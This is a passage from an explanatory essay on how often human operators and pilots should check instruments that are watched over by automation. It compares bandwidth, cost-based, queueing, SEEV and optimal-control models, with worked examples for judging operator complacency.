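With the whole screen visible, glances rose with bandwidth at an average slope of 0.47. With the circle, the average slope fell to 0.095, and no student's slope reached the full-view average. Students no longer looked more often at a pointer when it was moving fast. They still tended to be looking at a pointer when it was close to the line, possibly because they stayed on a dial once they saw that a crossing was near. They detected 31.1% of crossings with the circle, compared with 46.8% in full view.

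The difference in detection is a little hard to interpret because some presses would have counted by luck. In both conditions, a crossing occurred roughly once a second somewhere on the panel, and the researchers counted a press as correct if it came within half a second of a crossing. Students pressed more often when they could see the whole screen, so they probably had more lucky hits. The drop in the slope does not depend on key presses and is better evidence that movement in peripheral vision guided the students' eyes.

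Eisma, Bakay and de Winter concluded that salience, or how strongly something stands out, explains much of the link between bandwidth and looking. On this view, people look more at fast dials partly because they see them move, and not only because they have learned how often each dial needs a look. The experiment doesn't rule out such learning. The layout changed with every video, so students had only a minute to learn which dials were fast. Even with the circle, they spent more of their time on the fast dials towards the end of a video than at the start. Senders's students had at least ten hours of practice, and someone who has worked at the same control panel for years may rely on learned expectations much more. The circle also hid the dials, so students had to aim their eyes at a blank part of the screen, which may have discouraged them from looking around.

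### Can bandwidth show that someone is complacent?

People could look at an instrument at the right rate just because its movement draws their attention, which becomes a problem when automation fails without an obvious sign. If a fault freezes an altimeter's needle, a pilot who relies on its movement loses the cue to look. The controllers at Miami in 1976 had this problem when their radar processing failed and the picture still looked normal. A pilot who has for years looked at every instrument as often as its bandwidth requires might therefore be badly prepared for a frozen one.

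Peripheral vision also makes it harder to count looks. In a pilot experiment with larger dials and clearer lines, Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter found that a participant could do the task satisfactorily while staring at the centre of the screen. An eye tracker would have recorded no looks at any dial. Under a strict reading of Moray's definition, this participant would count as completely complacent.

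A deeper problem is that the sampling theorem gives the rate needed to reconstruct a signal, while an operator usually wants to know whether a reading is too high, too low or acceptable. Senders and colleagues acknowledged this and called the second task check-reading. Their own students were check-reading too. The experimenters could expect the frequency of looks to be proportional to bandwidth only because they had tried to make every pointer move over an equally wide range and had given every dial the same limits.

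Suppose a boiler room has two pressure gauges, each with a bandwidth of 0.05 hertz, so an operator must look at each one every ten seconds to reconstruct its signal. The first pressure never strays more than 1% from normal, while the second often comes close to the safety limit. An operator who looks at the first gauge once a minute is sampling far below 2*W*, but would learn almost nothing useful by looking more often. For the second gauge, even a look every ten seconds may be too few. If the pressure goes over the limit for three seconds, an operator who looks every ten has only a 30% chance of seeing it. In principle, the operator could reconstruct the peak afterwards, since reconstruction uses later readings as well as earlier ones, but by then it may be too late to open a valve.

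The conditional model is closer to what the operator wants, but its result depends heavily on how we state the goal. In the earlier example, the danger mark was two standard deviations above the average, and an unwatched pointer is past such a mark about 2.3% of the time. An observer who tolerated a 3% chance of the pointer being past the mark could therefore see it at its average once and never look again. This would be fine for someone who only wants to be 97% sure, at any given moment, that all is well, but useless for someone who has to respond every time the pointer passes the mark.

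Bandwidth is most useful where a failure acts through a slow physical process. If the automatic valve on a storage tank sticks open, the level can rise only as fast as the pump can fill the tank. An engineer who knows the flow rate and the size of the tank can calculate how soon it could overflow. If that would take an hour, there may be little point in checking the level every few seconds. But this calculation depends on how the level would change after a failure, not on the bandwidth of the level while the valve was working. Engineers may not know either very well in a working system.

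Many automation failures are sudden. An autopilot can disconnect in an instant, and a warning light is either on or off. A signal that jumps contains arbitrarily high frequencies, so the sampling theorem gives no finite rate that would capture it exactly. Senders and colleagues tested a similar signal by replacing one moving pointer with an indicator that showed only whether the signal was past its limit. They thought people might look more often, because the indicator gave no warning that a limit was near, or less often, because it was easier to read. The five students looked somewhat less often on average, but one looked much more often, and the theory could not determine which student was right.

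Readings from before a sudden failure don't help either. Someone who knew the exact bandwidth of the gauges' normal fluctuations in Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's experiment still wouldn't know whether to expect two failures in the next ten minutes or none in the next ten years. Good automation can make the problem worse. If an autopilot holds its height very precisely, the needle barely moves, so by the bandwidth standard the pilot hardly needs to look at it. That may be right if the autopilot is very reliable, but a steady needle doesn't establish that it is. Two autopilots could produce identical readings for a month even though one fails every few weeks and the other once in a decade, and the sampling theorem would give the same rate for both.

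## How do failure probability and cost set the rate?

A pilot should watch an unreliable autopilot more closely than a reliable one, and more closely still if a failure could bring the aircraft down. Moray (1980), in *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control*, noted that an early criticism of Senders's approach was that real displays differ in importance. A better model of the optimal rate would include how likely a failure is, how much harm it does, and how much time and effort each look takes.

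Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, presented an early model of this sort in *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample* (1970). The paper gives a procedure for deciding how long the supervisor of a process should wait between samples. After each sample, the supervisor uses the best information available to reset the controls, aiming to maximise a stated payoff.

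The procedure uses preposterior analysis, a Bayesian method for calculating the value of information before obtaining it. A supervisor can list the possible readings, calculate how much each would improve the control settings, and average those improvements, weighted by the probability of each reading. The result is the expected value of looking, which the supervisor can compare with the cost.

### How a reading loses its value

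In Moray's explanation of Sheridan's rule, the best interval between a supervisor's looks balances two effects. Waiting longer lowers the hourly cost of looking, but it also makes the last reading a poorer guide to the present state of the process, until eventually the reading is no better than knowing the long-run average.

Suppose an operator at a waterworks sets the chlorine dose to match what the river water needs, which depends on how dirty it is. Too little chlorine leaves germs alive and too much spoils the taste. We can assume that the cost of an error rises with its square, from £1 an hour for one unit to £4 for two and £9 for three. The dose needed has a standard deviation of three units, and the correlation between two readings falls exponentially with the time between them, reaching 37% after 20 hours. Between tests, the pump follows the best forecast, so the dose drifts back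 towards the average as the last reading gets older.

Just after a test, the expected cost of errors is zero. After *τ* hours it is 9(1 − e^(−*τ*/10)) pounds an hour, which comes to about £3.50 after five hours and £7.80 after 20. It never exceeds £9, the cost of ignoring the river and always giving the average dose. If a test costs *C* pounds and the operator tests every *T* hours, the average total cost per hour is:

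9 + [*C* − 90(1 − e^(−*T*/10))]/*T*

The term 90(1 − e^(−*T*/10)) is how much one test saves over the next *T* hours, compared with always giving the average dose. It approaches £90 as *T* increases but never reaches it, so a test is worth doing only if it costs less than £90, in which case there is a best interval between tests.

| Cost of a test | Best time between tests |
|---|---|
| £1 | 1.6 hours |
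| £10 | 5.7 hours |
| £45 | 16.8 hours |
| £80 | 37.6 hours |
| £90 or more | Never test |

With a £10 test, the operator who tests every 5.7 hours pays an average of £3.90 an hour for tests and errors combined. By the time the next test is due, the expected cost of errors has also risen to £3.90 an hour. The best time to test is always when these two figures match, because waiting longer lowers the average while errors cost less than the average, and raises it once they cost more.

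(Moray's version of the rule is slightly different. It compares the cost of looking per unit of time with the value that the last reading still has at the end of the interval, where the calculation needs its average value over the interval. Taken literally, it would have the operator test every 4.1 hours, which costs about 4% more.)

### What does a look cost?

Unlike a test at a waterworks, a glance at a gauge usually has no price. Moray distinguished several sorts of cost. Some are financial, such as energy, the hire of a communication channel or an observer's wages. Others depend only on which parts of the job the observer thinks matter. Moray was most interested in defining cost by the structure of the task, as the probability that looking at one thing will make the observer miss something important elsewhere.

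On this last definition, a display that takes a long time to read has a high cost. Moray and a colleague recorded the eye movements of radar operators, who rarely looked at a board of information called the tote. The recordings imply that their looks at it lasted about three seconds on average, compared with less than two for the fighter aircraft on the radar. Moray suggested that the tote held a lot of information and was hard to read.

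In Senders's model, an observer should look at a harder-to-read display for longer each time but just as often. In a model with costs, longer looks have a higher cost, so the observer should look less often. Under that model, making the tote easier to read should lead operators to look at it more often, so an increase in looking after a redesign needn't mean that they have become more conscientious.

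### Failures that last until someone notices

The waterworks operator has to keep adjusting the dose even when nothing has broken, but someone who supervises automation usually has nothing to adjust until it fails. For that supervisor, the best interval between checks depends on what happens to a failure that nobody sees.

Suppose a labelling machine occasionally slips and puts labels on crooked until someone resets it. Each look costs the operator *c*, the machine slips *r* times a minute on average, and every minute of crooked labels costs *k*. The operator looks every *T* minutes and never overlooks a slip. We can calculate the average cost per minute in three steps:

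1. There is one look every *T* minutes, so looking costs *c*/*T* per minute.
2. A slip is equally likely to begin at any point between looks, so it lasts *T*/2 minutes on average before the operator sees it, and costs *kT*/2.
3. There are *r* slips a minute, so crooked labels cost *rkT*/2 per minute.

The total is *c*/*T* + *rkT*/2. (This assumes that slips are rare enough for us to ignore the chance of two between looks.) A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which happens at:

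*T* = √(2*c*/(*rk*))

If a look costs £1, crooked labels cost £100 a minute and the machine slips once every 200 minutes, the best interval between looks is two minutes. If the machine slips only once every 20,000 minutes, the best interval is 20 minutes. A machine that is 100 times as reliable therefore still needs a tenth as many looks.

The optimal sampling rate depends on the failure rate *r* and the damage per minute *k* only through their product, so a machine that fails one-hundredth as often but does 100 times as much damage per minute should be checked just as often.

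With the more reliable machine, the operator and the company are better off overall, since the total cost falls from £1 a minute to 10p. But each slip lasts ten minutes on average instead of one, and costs £1,000 instead of £100. A manager who compared the two losses, and learned that the operator used to look every two minutes and now looked every 20, might well blame the bigger loss on complacency, even though the operator would be eutactic in both cases.

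The total cost changes slowly near the best interval. With the less reliable machine, an operator who looks every minute, or every four minutes, pays £1.25 a minute instead of the minimum of £1. An operator who looks every three minutes pays £1.08. This last operator is complacent by Moray's definition, but the complacency costs only 8p a minute. A researcher who wants to show that complacency matters should therefore report how much the shortfall in looking costs, as well as whether there is one. Operators may also find it hard to learn the best interval by trial and error, because such small differences in cost would take a long time to show up in their losses.

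The formula also uses a single failure rate, although many machines are more likely to fail at some times than at others. Suppose half of all slips happen just after someone changes the roll of labels, in periods that make up 5% of the working day. The machine is ten times as likely to slip during those periods as it is on average. If it slips once every 200 minutes overall, the operator should look about every 38 seconds during those periods and about every 2.8 minutes the rest of the time.

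The first operator looks about 25 times an hour, whereas one who looks every two minutes all day looks 30 times. The first operator's total cost is 15% lower. A researcher who took 30 looks an hour as the optimal rate, because the machine fails once every 200 minutes, would call the better operator complacent.

### Failures that disappear

Further along in the same factory, an automatic sorter pushes cracked jars off a conveyor belt. When it misses one, the jar stays in view for a minute before it drops into a sealed crate. A worker who looks at the belt during that minute can take the jar off. If no one removes it in time, the jar costs the company £500.

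The response window, *d*, is therefore one minute, and *L* is the loss from a missed jar. If the worker looks every *T* minutes, and *T* is at least as long as *d*, the chance of catching a given jar is *d*/*T*. The average cost per minute is:

*c*/*T* + *rL*(1 − *d*/*T*) = *rL* + (*c* − *rLd*)/*T*

The worker should look every *d* minutes if *rLd* is greater than *c*, and otherwise never look. If *c* − *rLd* is negative, a shorter interval reduces the cost until the worker is looking every *d* minutes and catching every jar. Looking more often than that adds cost without catching anything more. If *c* − *rLd* is positive, a longer interval always reduces the cost.

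With £1 looks, the costs per minute are as follows.

| Policy | One missed jar every 200 minutes | One missed jar every 2,000 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Look every minute | £1.00 | £1.00 |
| Look every two minutes | £1.75 | £0.63 |
| Look every ten minutes | £2.35 | £0.33 |
| Never look | £2.50 | £0.25 |

There is no sensible compromise because a look at the belt can only catch a jar that arrived in the last minute. If looks are more than a minute apart, each is worth the same amount, *rLd*, however long the gap, so if one look is worth its cost, they all are. A look at the labelling machine is worth more after a longer gap, because the chance of finding a slip in progress keeps growing while nobody looks.

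The best policy switches from never looking to looking every minute when the sorter misses one jar every 500 minutes. Near that rate, a small disagreement about the loss from each missed jar can change which policy is best. Suppose the sorter misses jars at exactly that rate, and the company puts the loss at £450 while a regulator puts it at £550. A worker who never looks at the belt is then eutactic by the company's figure and as complacent as possible by the regulator's. With the labelling machine, the same proportional disagreement about *k* would change the best interval by only about a tenth.

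The gauge malfunctions in Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's experiment disappeared after ten seconds, so participants could catch one only by looking within that time. Participants with highly reliable automation had a malfunction to detect every 300 seconds on average, which gave each look about a 1 in 30 chance of catching one. With less reliable automation, the chance was about 1 in 9. If missing a malfunction was as bad as having to look 20 times, participants should have looked every ten seconds when reliability was low and never when it was high. If it was as bad as having to look 50 times, they should have looked every ten seconds in both conditions. The instructions did not make clear which comparison was right.

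An optimal monitor in this model catches either every failure or none, but the groups in that experiment caught 33% and 82%. Mistakes could explain such figures. So could averaging people who look constantly with people who hardly look, or a cost of looking that changes from moment to moment.

Suppose the worker at the conveyor belt is busy half the time, when a look costs £1, and idle the other half, when it costs 10p. If the sorter misses one jar every 2,000 minutes, a look is worth 25p. The worker should then look every minute while idle and never while busy, and would catch half the missed jars. If the sorter improved to one missed jar every 10,000 minutes, a look would be worth only 5p, and the worker should stop looking even when idle. With many levels of busyness, the optimal rate would fall in many small steps as the sorter improved.

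### Damage that stops growing

Many failures combine features of the crooked labels and the cracked jars. Suppose a tank springs a leak that loses £100 of product a minute and empties the tank in ten minutes. The loss grows while the leak goes unnoticed, but after ten minutes no product is left to save.

The square-root formula for the labelling machine still applies as long as the best interval is shorter than ten minutes. If a look costs £1, the best interval reaches ten minutes when there is one leak every 5,000 minutes. Each look then has a 1 in 500 chance of finding a leak in progress and saves £500 on average if it does, so it is worth exactly £1. If leaks are any rarer, a look is worth less than it costs no matter how long the operator waits, so the operator should stop looking.

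The next table compares the three examples.

| Average time between failures | Crooked labels | Cracked jars | Leaking tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 minutes | Every minute | Every minute | Every minute |
| 200 minutes | Every 2 minutes | Every minute | Every 2 minutes |
| 400 minutes | Every 2.8 minutes | Every minute | Every 2.8 minutes |
| 2,000 minutes | Every 6.3 minutes | Never | Every 6.3 minutes |
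| 20,000 minutes | Every 20 minutes | Never | Never |

Whether people should look less often as automation becomes more reliable depends on what happens to a failure that nobody sees. With the labels, they should look less often but never stop. With the jars, they should look just as often when failures drop from one every 50 minutes to one every 400, but stop completely if failures become slightly rarer still. With the tank, they should cut back gradually and then stop.

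Someone who watches the belt just as closely after the eightfold improvement may have worked out that watching that closely is still worthwhile, or may not have noticed the improvement.

The answer "never" also depends on the operator knowing the failure rate, since an operator who has stopped looking may not find out that the rate has gone up. It applies only to looks made solely to catch this one failure. A worker who passes the belt anyway on the way to the labelling machine may as well glance at it.

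### How close do people come to the optimum?

Moray pointed out that working out the best interval, and then judging when it has run out, is a second task that the operator has to finish before the next look is due. We might therefore expect people to get the interval wrong even when they know all the costs.

Sheridan and Rouse (1972), in *Supervisory sampling and control*, compared people with the optimal strategy in a prediction task. Participants predicted, at their own pace, the output of a second-order filter, which smoothed random noise into a more gradual movement. As in the waterworks example, their score combined the cost of sampling, averaged over time, with the square of their errors. They departed from the optimal strategy in several consistent ways. In particular, they tended not to choose long prediction intervals even when these were optimal.

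Sheridan and Rouse also worked backwards from each person's behaviour to look for the task in which it would have been closest to optimal. At the waterworks, an operator who tests every 2.8 hours, when the best interval is 5.7, would be behaving optimally if a £10 test cost only about £3, or if errors cost 3.4 times as much as they really do. The operator may be underrating the cost of tests or overrating the harm from a wrong dose, and we can't tell which from the timing of the tests.

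A third possibility is that people forecast badly. According to Moray, experiments by Sheridan and Rouse showed that people fell short of the optimum because they used too little of the available information for prediction. The output of a second-order filter has momentum, so a good forecast uses its speed and direction as well as its position. If someone uses only the position, their readings go out of date sooner.

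An operator who forecasts poorly may therefore be right to test more often. Suppose a test at the waterworks costs £45 and the best interval for an ideal forecaster is 16.8 hours. If the operator leaves the dose at the level of the last reading instead of letting it drift back towards the average, the best interval falls to about 12 hours. An operator who tested every 12 hours would be sceptical compared with an ideal forecaster, but eutactic compared with anyone who forecast in the same simple way. Teaching the operator to forecast better would help more than telling them to test less often.

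Two later experiments compared people with an optimal dynamic decision model. In one, participants only monitored a process, and in the other they also had to control it. In both, the intervals between their samples tended to differ significantly from the optimum, but the size and direction of the difference varied across conditions. When people only monitored, every participant's intervals were significantly correlated with the optimal ones, so they tended to wait longer when they should have, even if they got the length wrong. When they also had to control the process, the correlation was significant in only three of eight cases, possibly because controlling the process left them less time to think about when to look.

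More recent experiments have put an explicit price on information. In *Costly information sampling* (2019), people could pay for information before a pointing task with a monetary reward. They adjusted correctly when the cost structure changed, but almost all of them bought more information than the optimal rule called for. In *Information sampling behavior with explicit sampling costs*, participants took too many samples in one condition and did not differ significantly from the optimum in the other. The scatter of the samples they had just seen also affected when they stopped, although an ideal observer would ignore it. This may be because they had not fully learned how scattered the samples usually were.

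These experiments give little support to the idea that people are generally too lazy to look. But they tested how much information people gather before acting, not when people check on something that is probably fine. Someone checking a reliable machine almost always learns only that it is still working, whereas every sample bought before pointing at a target gives some information about where to point.

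### Learning when to look

An experiment on eye movements comes closer to monitoring. *Computational elements of natural vision* (Rothkopf and Hayhoe, 2025) describes a task in which participants had to detect one brief event on each trial, at one of two places on a screen. Within a block of 20 trials, events at each place lasted the same length of time, but participants had to learn how long that was.

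At the start of a block they divided their time equally between the two places. As they learned, they spent more time at the place with the shorter events. This makes sense because the events disappeared, like the cracked jars. If events on the left last two seconds and events on the right last half a second, a person can look away from the left for almost two seconds without missing anything there, but from the right for less than half a second.

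As participants learned, they got better at detecting events when the events were short, but slightly worse when the events were long and the task was easy. To explain this, the researchers built a series of models, starting with an ideal observer whose only weakness was an imperfect sense of time. They then added the natural variation in how long people keep their eyes in one place, a penalty for each eye movement between the two places, and a minimum time for each look. In the complete model, which fitted best, participants were willing to give up about 1.55 percentage points of detection probability to avoid one eye movement.

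The effort of moving the eyes explains why performance got worse in the easy conditions. Once people knew that the events lasted a long time, they could save effort by moving their eyes less and still catch nearly all of them, though they missed a few more than before. In a study of automation, detection that fell as people gained experience would look like a classic sign of complacency.

The researchers estimated the cost of an eye movement from how people behaved, which risks circular reasoning, because almost anyone who looks too rarely will seem optimal if we assume that they find looking unpleasant enough. The estimate is more convincing because roughly the same cost fitted different participants and conditions, and the model then predicted, without further adjustment, how people's looking would change over the trials. The model would have explained very little if the researchers had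 needed a new cost for every condition.

Rothkopf and Hayhoe present this as an alternative to calling people suboptimal when they fall short of what the researcher thinks they ought to do. That is reasonable for a study of how people choose where to look, but it doesn't settle whether a monitor is complacent. A passenger has no reason to accept a greater risk to save the pilot some eye movements, so whether the pilot is complacent depends on whether we count the pilot's effort as part of the cost of a look.

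### Rare failures

Participants in the eye-movement experiment had an event to find on every trial, but an operator who supervises good automation may go for weeks without one. An optimal monitor of the labelling machine finds a slip on one look in 100 if the machine slips every 200 minutes, and on one look in 1,000 if it slips every 20,000 minutes, or about once in 42 eight-hour shifts.

Moray expected people to have great difficulty with such rare events. From reviews of how people handle probabilities, he concluded that they tend to demand too much information and wait too long before deciding. This fits the over-sampling in the later experiments. If people overestimate how often a rare failure happens, they will look often enough to catch it but have less time for everything else. Moray thought the greater danger was that they would treat a low probability as zero. With practice, they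 might stop looking at that display altogether.

Learning theory predicts the same thing. An action that is never rewarded gradually disappears, and a look that never finds anything important may not feel rewarding. At the labelling machine, stopping would be a serious mistake, because an unnoticed slip costs £100 a minute indefinitely. If cracked jars are rare enough, never looking for them is the best policy, but the worker would have reached it without comparing the costs. If the loss from a missed jar then rose from £500 to £50,000, that worker would probably not start looking again, whereas one who had compared the costs would.

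Moray suggested two remedies. Trainers might use schedules of rewards to keep people looking for rare failures, since conditioning experiments had shown that the right schedule can keep a behaviour going for a very long time with little or no further reward. A computer could also log which displays an operator has called up and give a reminder when one has gone unchecked for too long. It could model the operator's habits and suggest a better pattern of looking, though Moray worried that operators might come to rely on it exclusively.

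According to the formulas, a reminder's usefulness depends heavily on its interval. A reminder every 20 minutes would be ideal for the more reliable labelling machine. At the conveyor belt, the same reminder would let 95% of the cracked jars through if the sorter misses a jar every 200 minutes. If the sorter misses one every 2,000 minutes, the worker would be better off without any reminder.

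## How should looks be shared among competing tasks?

At the labelling machine, a look always cost £1. A pilot can't read the altimeter and the airspeed indicator at once, so looking at the altimeter means not watching the speed. This does little harm while the speed is steady, but could do much more if the speed is drifting towards a stall. Sheridan's model of a single process requires us to know the cost of a look in advance. When someone has several things to watch, we have to work out that cost from what could go wrong elsewhere during the look.

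### Carbonell's queue

Jaime Carbonell (1966), in *A Queueing Model of Many-Instrument Visual Sampling*, compared a cockpit's instruments to customers queueing for the pilot's attention. The pilot deals with one instrument at a time, and each instrument rejoins the queue afterward. The next look goes to the most urgent instrument, even if another has waited longer.

Senders, Carbonell and Ward (1969), in *Human Visual Sampling Processes*, set out the calculation in detail. For each instrument, it runs as follows:

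1. Forecast the present reading from the last one. If the pilot is not correcting the aircraft, the best forecast is the last reading, because a high-performance plane does not return to its course by itself. If the pilot is correcting it, the forecast moves towards the desired value.
2. Calculate how uncertain the forecast is. After *t* seconds its variance is *σ*²(1 − *ρ*² + *Ht*), where *σ*² is the variance of the instrument's random fluctuations, *ρ* is the correlation between readings *t* seconds apart, and *H* is a small constant that allows for forgetting and for a sustained drift.
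3. Use the forecast and its variance to find *P*, the probability that the reading is now outside its limits.
4. Multiply *C*, the cost of going outside the limits, by the odds, *P*/(1 − *P*). The result is the instrument's risk.
5. Add up the risks of all the other instruments. This total is the cost of looking at this one.

The pilot looks at the instrument for which the total is lowest, which is always the one with the highest risk of its own.

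The odds are almost the same as the probability when *P* is small, but they grow without limit as *P* approaches 100%. Because of the constant *H*, *P* keeps rising while the pilot looks elsewhere. The pilot therefore eventually looks at even a fairly unimportant instrument.

### A panel with three gauges

Suppose a pilot watches altitude, speed and engine temperature, and takes one look a second. Going outside the limits costs 100 for altitude, 40 for speed and 10 for temperature. Just after a look, the pilot knows that the reading is normal. The probability that it has gone outside its limits then rises by one percentage point a second for altitude, two for speed and three for temperature. (These are far higher than in a real aircraft, to keep the arithmetic short.)

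The pilot last looked at altitude one second ago, at speed two seconds ago and at temperature five seconds ago, so the probabilities are 1%, 4% and 15%. The risks are 1.01, 1.67 and 1.76. Looking at altitude would leave a risk of 3.43 on the other two gauges, looking at speed would leave 2.77, and looking at temperature would leave 2.68. The pilot should look at the temperature, although it matters least. (With plain probabilities instead of odds, the risks would be 1.00, 1.60 and 1.50, and the pilot should look at the speed.)

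If every reading turns out to be normal, the next few seconds go like this:

| Second | Altitude risk | Speed risk | Temperature risk | Look at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 1.67 | 1.76 | Temperature |
| 2 | 2.04 | 2.55 | 0.31 | Speed |
| 3 | 3.09 | 0.82 | 0.64 | Altitude |
| 4 | 1.01 | 1.67 | 0.99 | Speed |
| 5 | 2.04 | 0.82 | 1.36 | Altitude |

The risks in the sixth second are the same as in the first, so the pattern repeats every five seconds. The optimal rates are 24 looks a minute for altitude, 24 for speed and 12 for temperature.

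Suppose that in the fourth second the pilot finds the speed close to its limit. By the fifth second, the probability that the speed has passed that limit might be 10% instead of 2%, which raises the speed's risk from 0.82 to 4.44. The pilot should look at the speed again and leave the altimeter for later, although nothing about the altitude has changed. A researcher who recorded only looks at the altimeter would see an unusually long gap and might attribute it to complacency.

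### How well does the model match real pilots?

Senders and colleagues recorded three pilots' eye movements and the instrument signals in a Link trainer, an early flight simulator. They then ran Carbonell's model on the recorded signals for seven stretches of flight. Each run produced 240 looks of 0.4 seconds each, covering 96 seconds of flying.

The pilots supplied many of the model's inputs in a questionnaire. They estimated how serious a deviation on each instrument would be and how large a deviation they would tolerate. They also drew curves showing how their concern would grow, from none to "total panic", if an instrument stopped working.

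The table shows how one pilot shared looks during a full-circle turn.

| Instrument | Pilot's looks | Model's looks |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch and roll | 41.9% | 43.8% |
| Altimeter | 25.4% | 20.4% |
| Heading | 25.0% | 27.9% |
| Airspeed | 7.0% | 7.9% |
| Rate of climb | 0.7% | 0.0% |

Carbonell's model accounted for more than 95% of the variance in how pilots shared their looks, over all the pilots and phases of flight. It did better than Senders's bandwidth rule wherever the researchers compared the two. In one case, the correlation with the pilot's looks was 0.97 for his model and 0.73 for the bandwidth rule.

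However, the researchers had to tune the model to each pilot and phase. For one phase, the pilot in the table first marked the rate-of-climb instrument as not applicable, then gave it a cost. The pilot hardly ever looked at the instrument, so a cost of zero fitted better. Another pilot had rubbed out a set of costs and written in new ones, but the old figures were still legible and fitted better. The researchers suspected that thinking too hard about a habitual skill had made the pilots' answers less accurate.

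Choosing costs to fit a pilot's behaviour risks circular reasoning, as it does with the cost of an eye movement. If the pilot should have been watching the rate of climb, assigning it a cost of zero would make the neglect look optimal. Accusing a pilot of complacency normally requires costs that someone other than the pilot can defend.

### SEEV: from description to prescription

Christopher Wickens, a psychologist who studies attention in aviation, developed a simpler model with several colleagues. Its name, SEEV, stands for salience, effort, expectancy and value. A common form of it is:

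*P*(*A*) = *sS* − *efEF* + *exEX* + *vV*

*P*(*A*) is how strongly an area *A*, such as a display or a window, attracts looks. Researchers convert it into a share of all looks by comparing it with the figures for other areas. The lower-case letters are weights, and the capitals stand for the four influences:

- Salience (*S*) is how much events in the area stand out.
- Effort (*EF*) is how hard it is to move the eyes or head there from wherever the person is looking now.
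- Expectancy (*EX*) is how likely the person is to find new information there. Researchers often base it on bandwidth.
- Value (*V*) is how much the information matters to the person's tasks.

The full formula describes where people look, whether or not they should. It includes salience and effort, which affect where a pilot looks but not how useful the information is. For example, a flashing light may attract a pilot's eyes after the pilot already knows what it means, and an important gauge may get few looks because it is overhead and awkward to see. Without salience and effort, the formula depends only on expectancy and value, and becomes a rule for where a pilot *should* look.

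The prescriptive version usually multiplies expectancy by value instead of adding them. A display that has nothing to do with the pilot's job has a value of zero, so it gets no looks, even if it changes constantly. If the two were added, its constant changes would still attract looks.

Dropping effort from the standard completely may go too far. If turning towards the overhead gauge takes an extra second, the pilot has one less second for other instruments. A pilot who looks at the gauge less often than its expected value implies may be sensibly allowing for that lost time. A better standard leaves out only the discomfort of turning and still counts the lost time.

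In *Attentional Models of Multitask Pilot Performance Using Advanced Display Technology*, Wickens, Goh and colleagues tested an expected-value model in a realistic flight simulation. Twelve instrument-rated pilots, who are qualified to fly without seeing outside, received information about traffic and flight settings by voice, on a display or both. They also watched for other aircraft and read messages back. The model accounted for 94% of the variance in where they looked, and for 90% in a second experiment. These results are more impressive than similar figures from a model tuned to each pilot, because the researchers had derived the model from an earlier experiment.

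Even so, a high explained variance doesn't establish that pilots were eutactic, because researchers usually calculate it from a correlation, which can be perfect when the amounts are wrong. Suppose the optimal shares for three displays are 10%, 30% and 60%, and a pilot's actual shares are about 22%, 32% and 47%. Each actual share is exactly half as far from an equal split as the optimal share is, so the correlation is perfect and the model explains 100% of the variance. Yet the pilot looks at the first display more than twice as often as is optimal, and at the third about a fifth less often.

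SEEV also gives only the share of looks each area should get, so we can't use it to judge whether a person looks often enough in total. A pilot who daydreams for half the flight but divides the remaining looks in the right proportions would match the prescription perfectly. Researchers can fix this by counting "nowhere useful" as another area, with a value of zero.

An extended version called N-SEEV predicts whether people will notice an event, which depends partly on how far it is from where they are looking. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) compared its predictions with the results of 35 studies of pilots who missed events and found a correlation of 0.72, so the model accounted for about half of the variance. Designers can also use SEEV before anyone has flown with a new display. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009) described how SEEV directs the attention of a simulated operator in MIDAS,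 a NASA program that predicts how people will work with a system.

### Looking in order to steer

A pilot who is flying by hand moves the controls in response to the instruments, and those movements change what the instruments show. This caused a problem for the bandwidth rule in the Link trainer. On final approach, one pilot kept the needles for the path to the runway very steady. The needles' movement had a power of 0.018, compared with 0.120 for another pilot. Senders and colleagues inferred that close attention had kept the needles steady. But so little movement was left that they could not estimate its bandwidth reliably, and the rule prescribed far more looks at the needles than the pilot made. For this pilot, prescribed and actual looks were negatively correlated.

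Baron and Kleinman (1968), in *The Human as an Optimal Controller and Information Processor*, avoided the problem by working backwards from control. They assumed that a well-trained operator steers as well as human limits allow. In their model, the operator sees every display after a short delay and with random error, or noise. The noise is lowest for the display the operator is looking at, higher for one in the corner of the eye, and high for every display while the eyes are moving.

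From these noisy readings, the operator forms the best possible estimate of what the vehicle is doing and steers by it. A worse estimate leads to worse steering, so the optimal way to share attention is the one that does least damage to control. If all control movements take equal effort, and the displays are unrelated, the quantity to minimize is the sum over all displays of:

*g*²*e*

Here *e* is the average squared error in the operator's estimate, and *g* is how strongly the operator's control movements respond to that estimate. Looking at one display more reduces its *e* but increases *e* for the others. When *g* is large, small misjudgements produce large steering errors, so the display deserves more attention.

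Baron and Kleinman worked through an example with two identical displays, in which moving the eyes took a tenth of a second each way. The best cycle lasted about 1.1 seconds, with 0.2 seconds spent on eye movements and about 0.45 seconds on each display. As they made one of the two processes more stable, the optimal share of time spent looking at it fell, until the best policy was to control it using peripheral vision alone.

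They had no suitable data to test these numbers, so the example illustrates the method but is not evidence of how people behave. An earlier experiment with two displays had found cycles of 2.5 to 3 seconds, but its signals changed more slowly.

When automation takes over the steering, the operator's reason for looking changes. Senders and colleagues considered whether someone supervising an automatic system would keep looking as if still in control, so that automation reduced manual work but not visual work, or would look only as often as monitoring requires. They predicted that people would behave more like monitors. If so, a pilot who looks at the altimeter less often after switching on the autopilot may just no longer need it for steering, and how often pilots look under manual control would be the wrong standard for judging complacency.

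### Different verdicts on the same pilot

We can compare the models by returning to the panel with three gauges. Suppose an autopilot now holds the altitude and a computer regulates the engine temperature, while the pilot controls the speed by hand. The pilot still takes 60 looks a minute, 15 of them at the altimeter.

The costs and risks are the same as before. The autopilot keeps the altimeter's needle steady, so its bandwidth is only 0.01 hertz, compared with 0.1 for speed and 0.05 for temperature. In the expected-value model, we can use bandwidth as the expectancy and the cost of going outside the limits as the value. Multiplying them gives 1 for altitude, 4 for speed and 0.5 for temperature, so altitude should get 1/5.5 of the looks, or about 11 a minute.

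| Model | What it counts as optimal | Altimeter looks per minute | Label for 15 looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders's bandwidth rule | Enough readings to reconstruct the signal | 1.2 | Sceptical |
| Carbonell's queue | The least risk on the other instruments at each look | 24 | Complacent |
| Expected value | Looks in proportion to expectancy times value | 11 | Sceptical |
| Optimal control | The least damage to the pilot's own steering | 0 | Sceptical |

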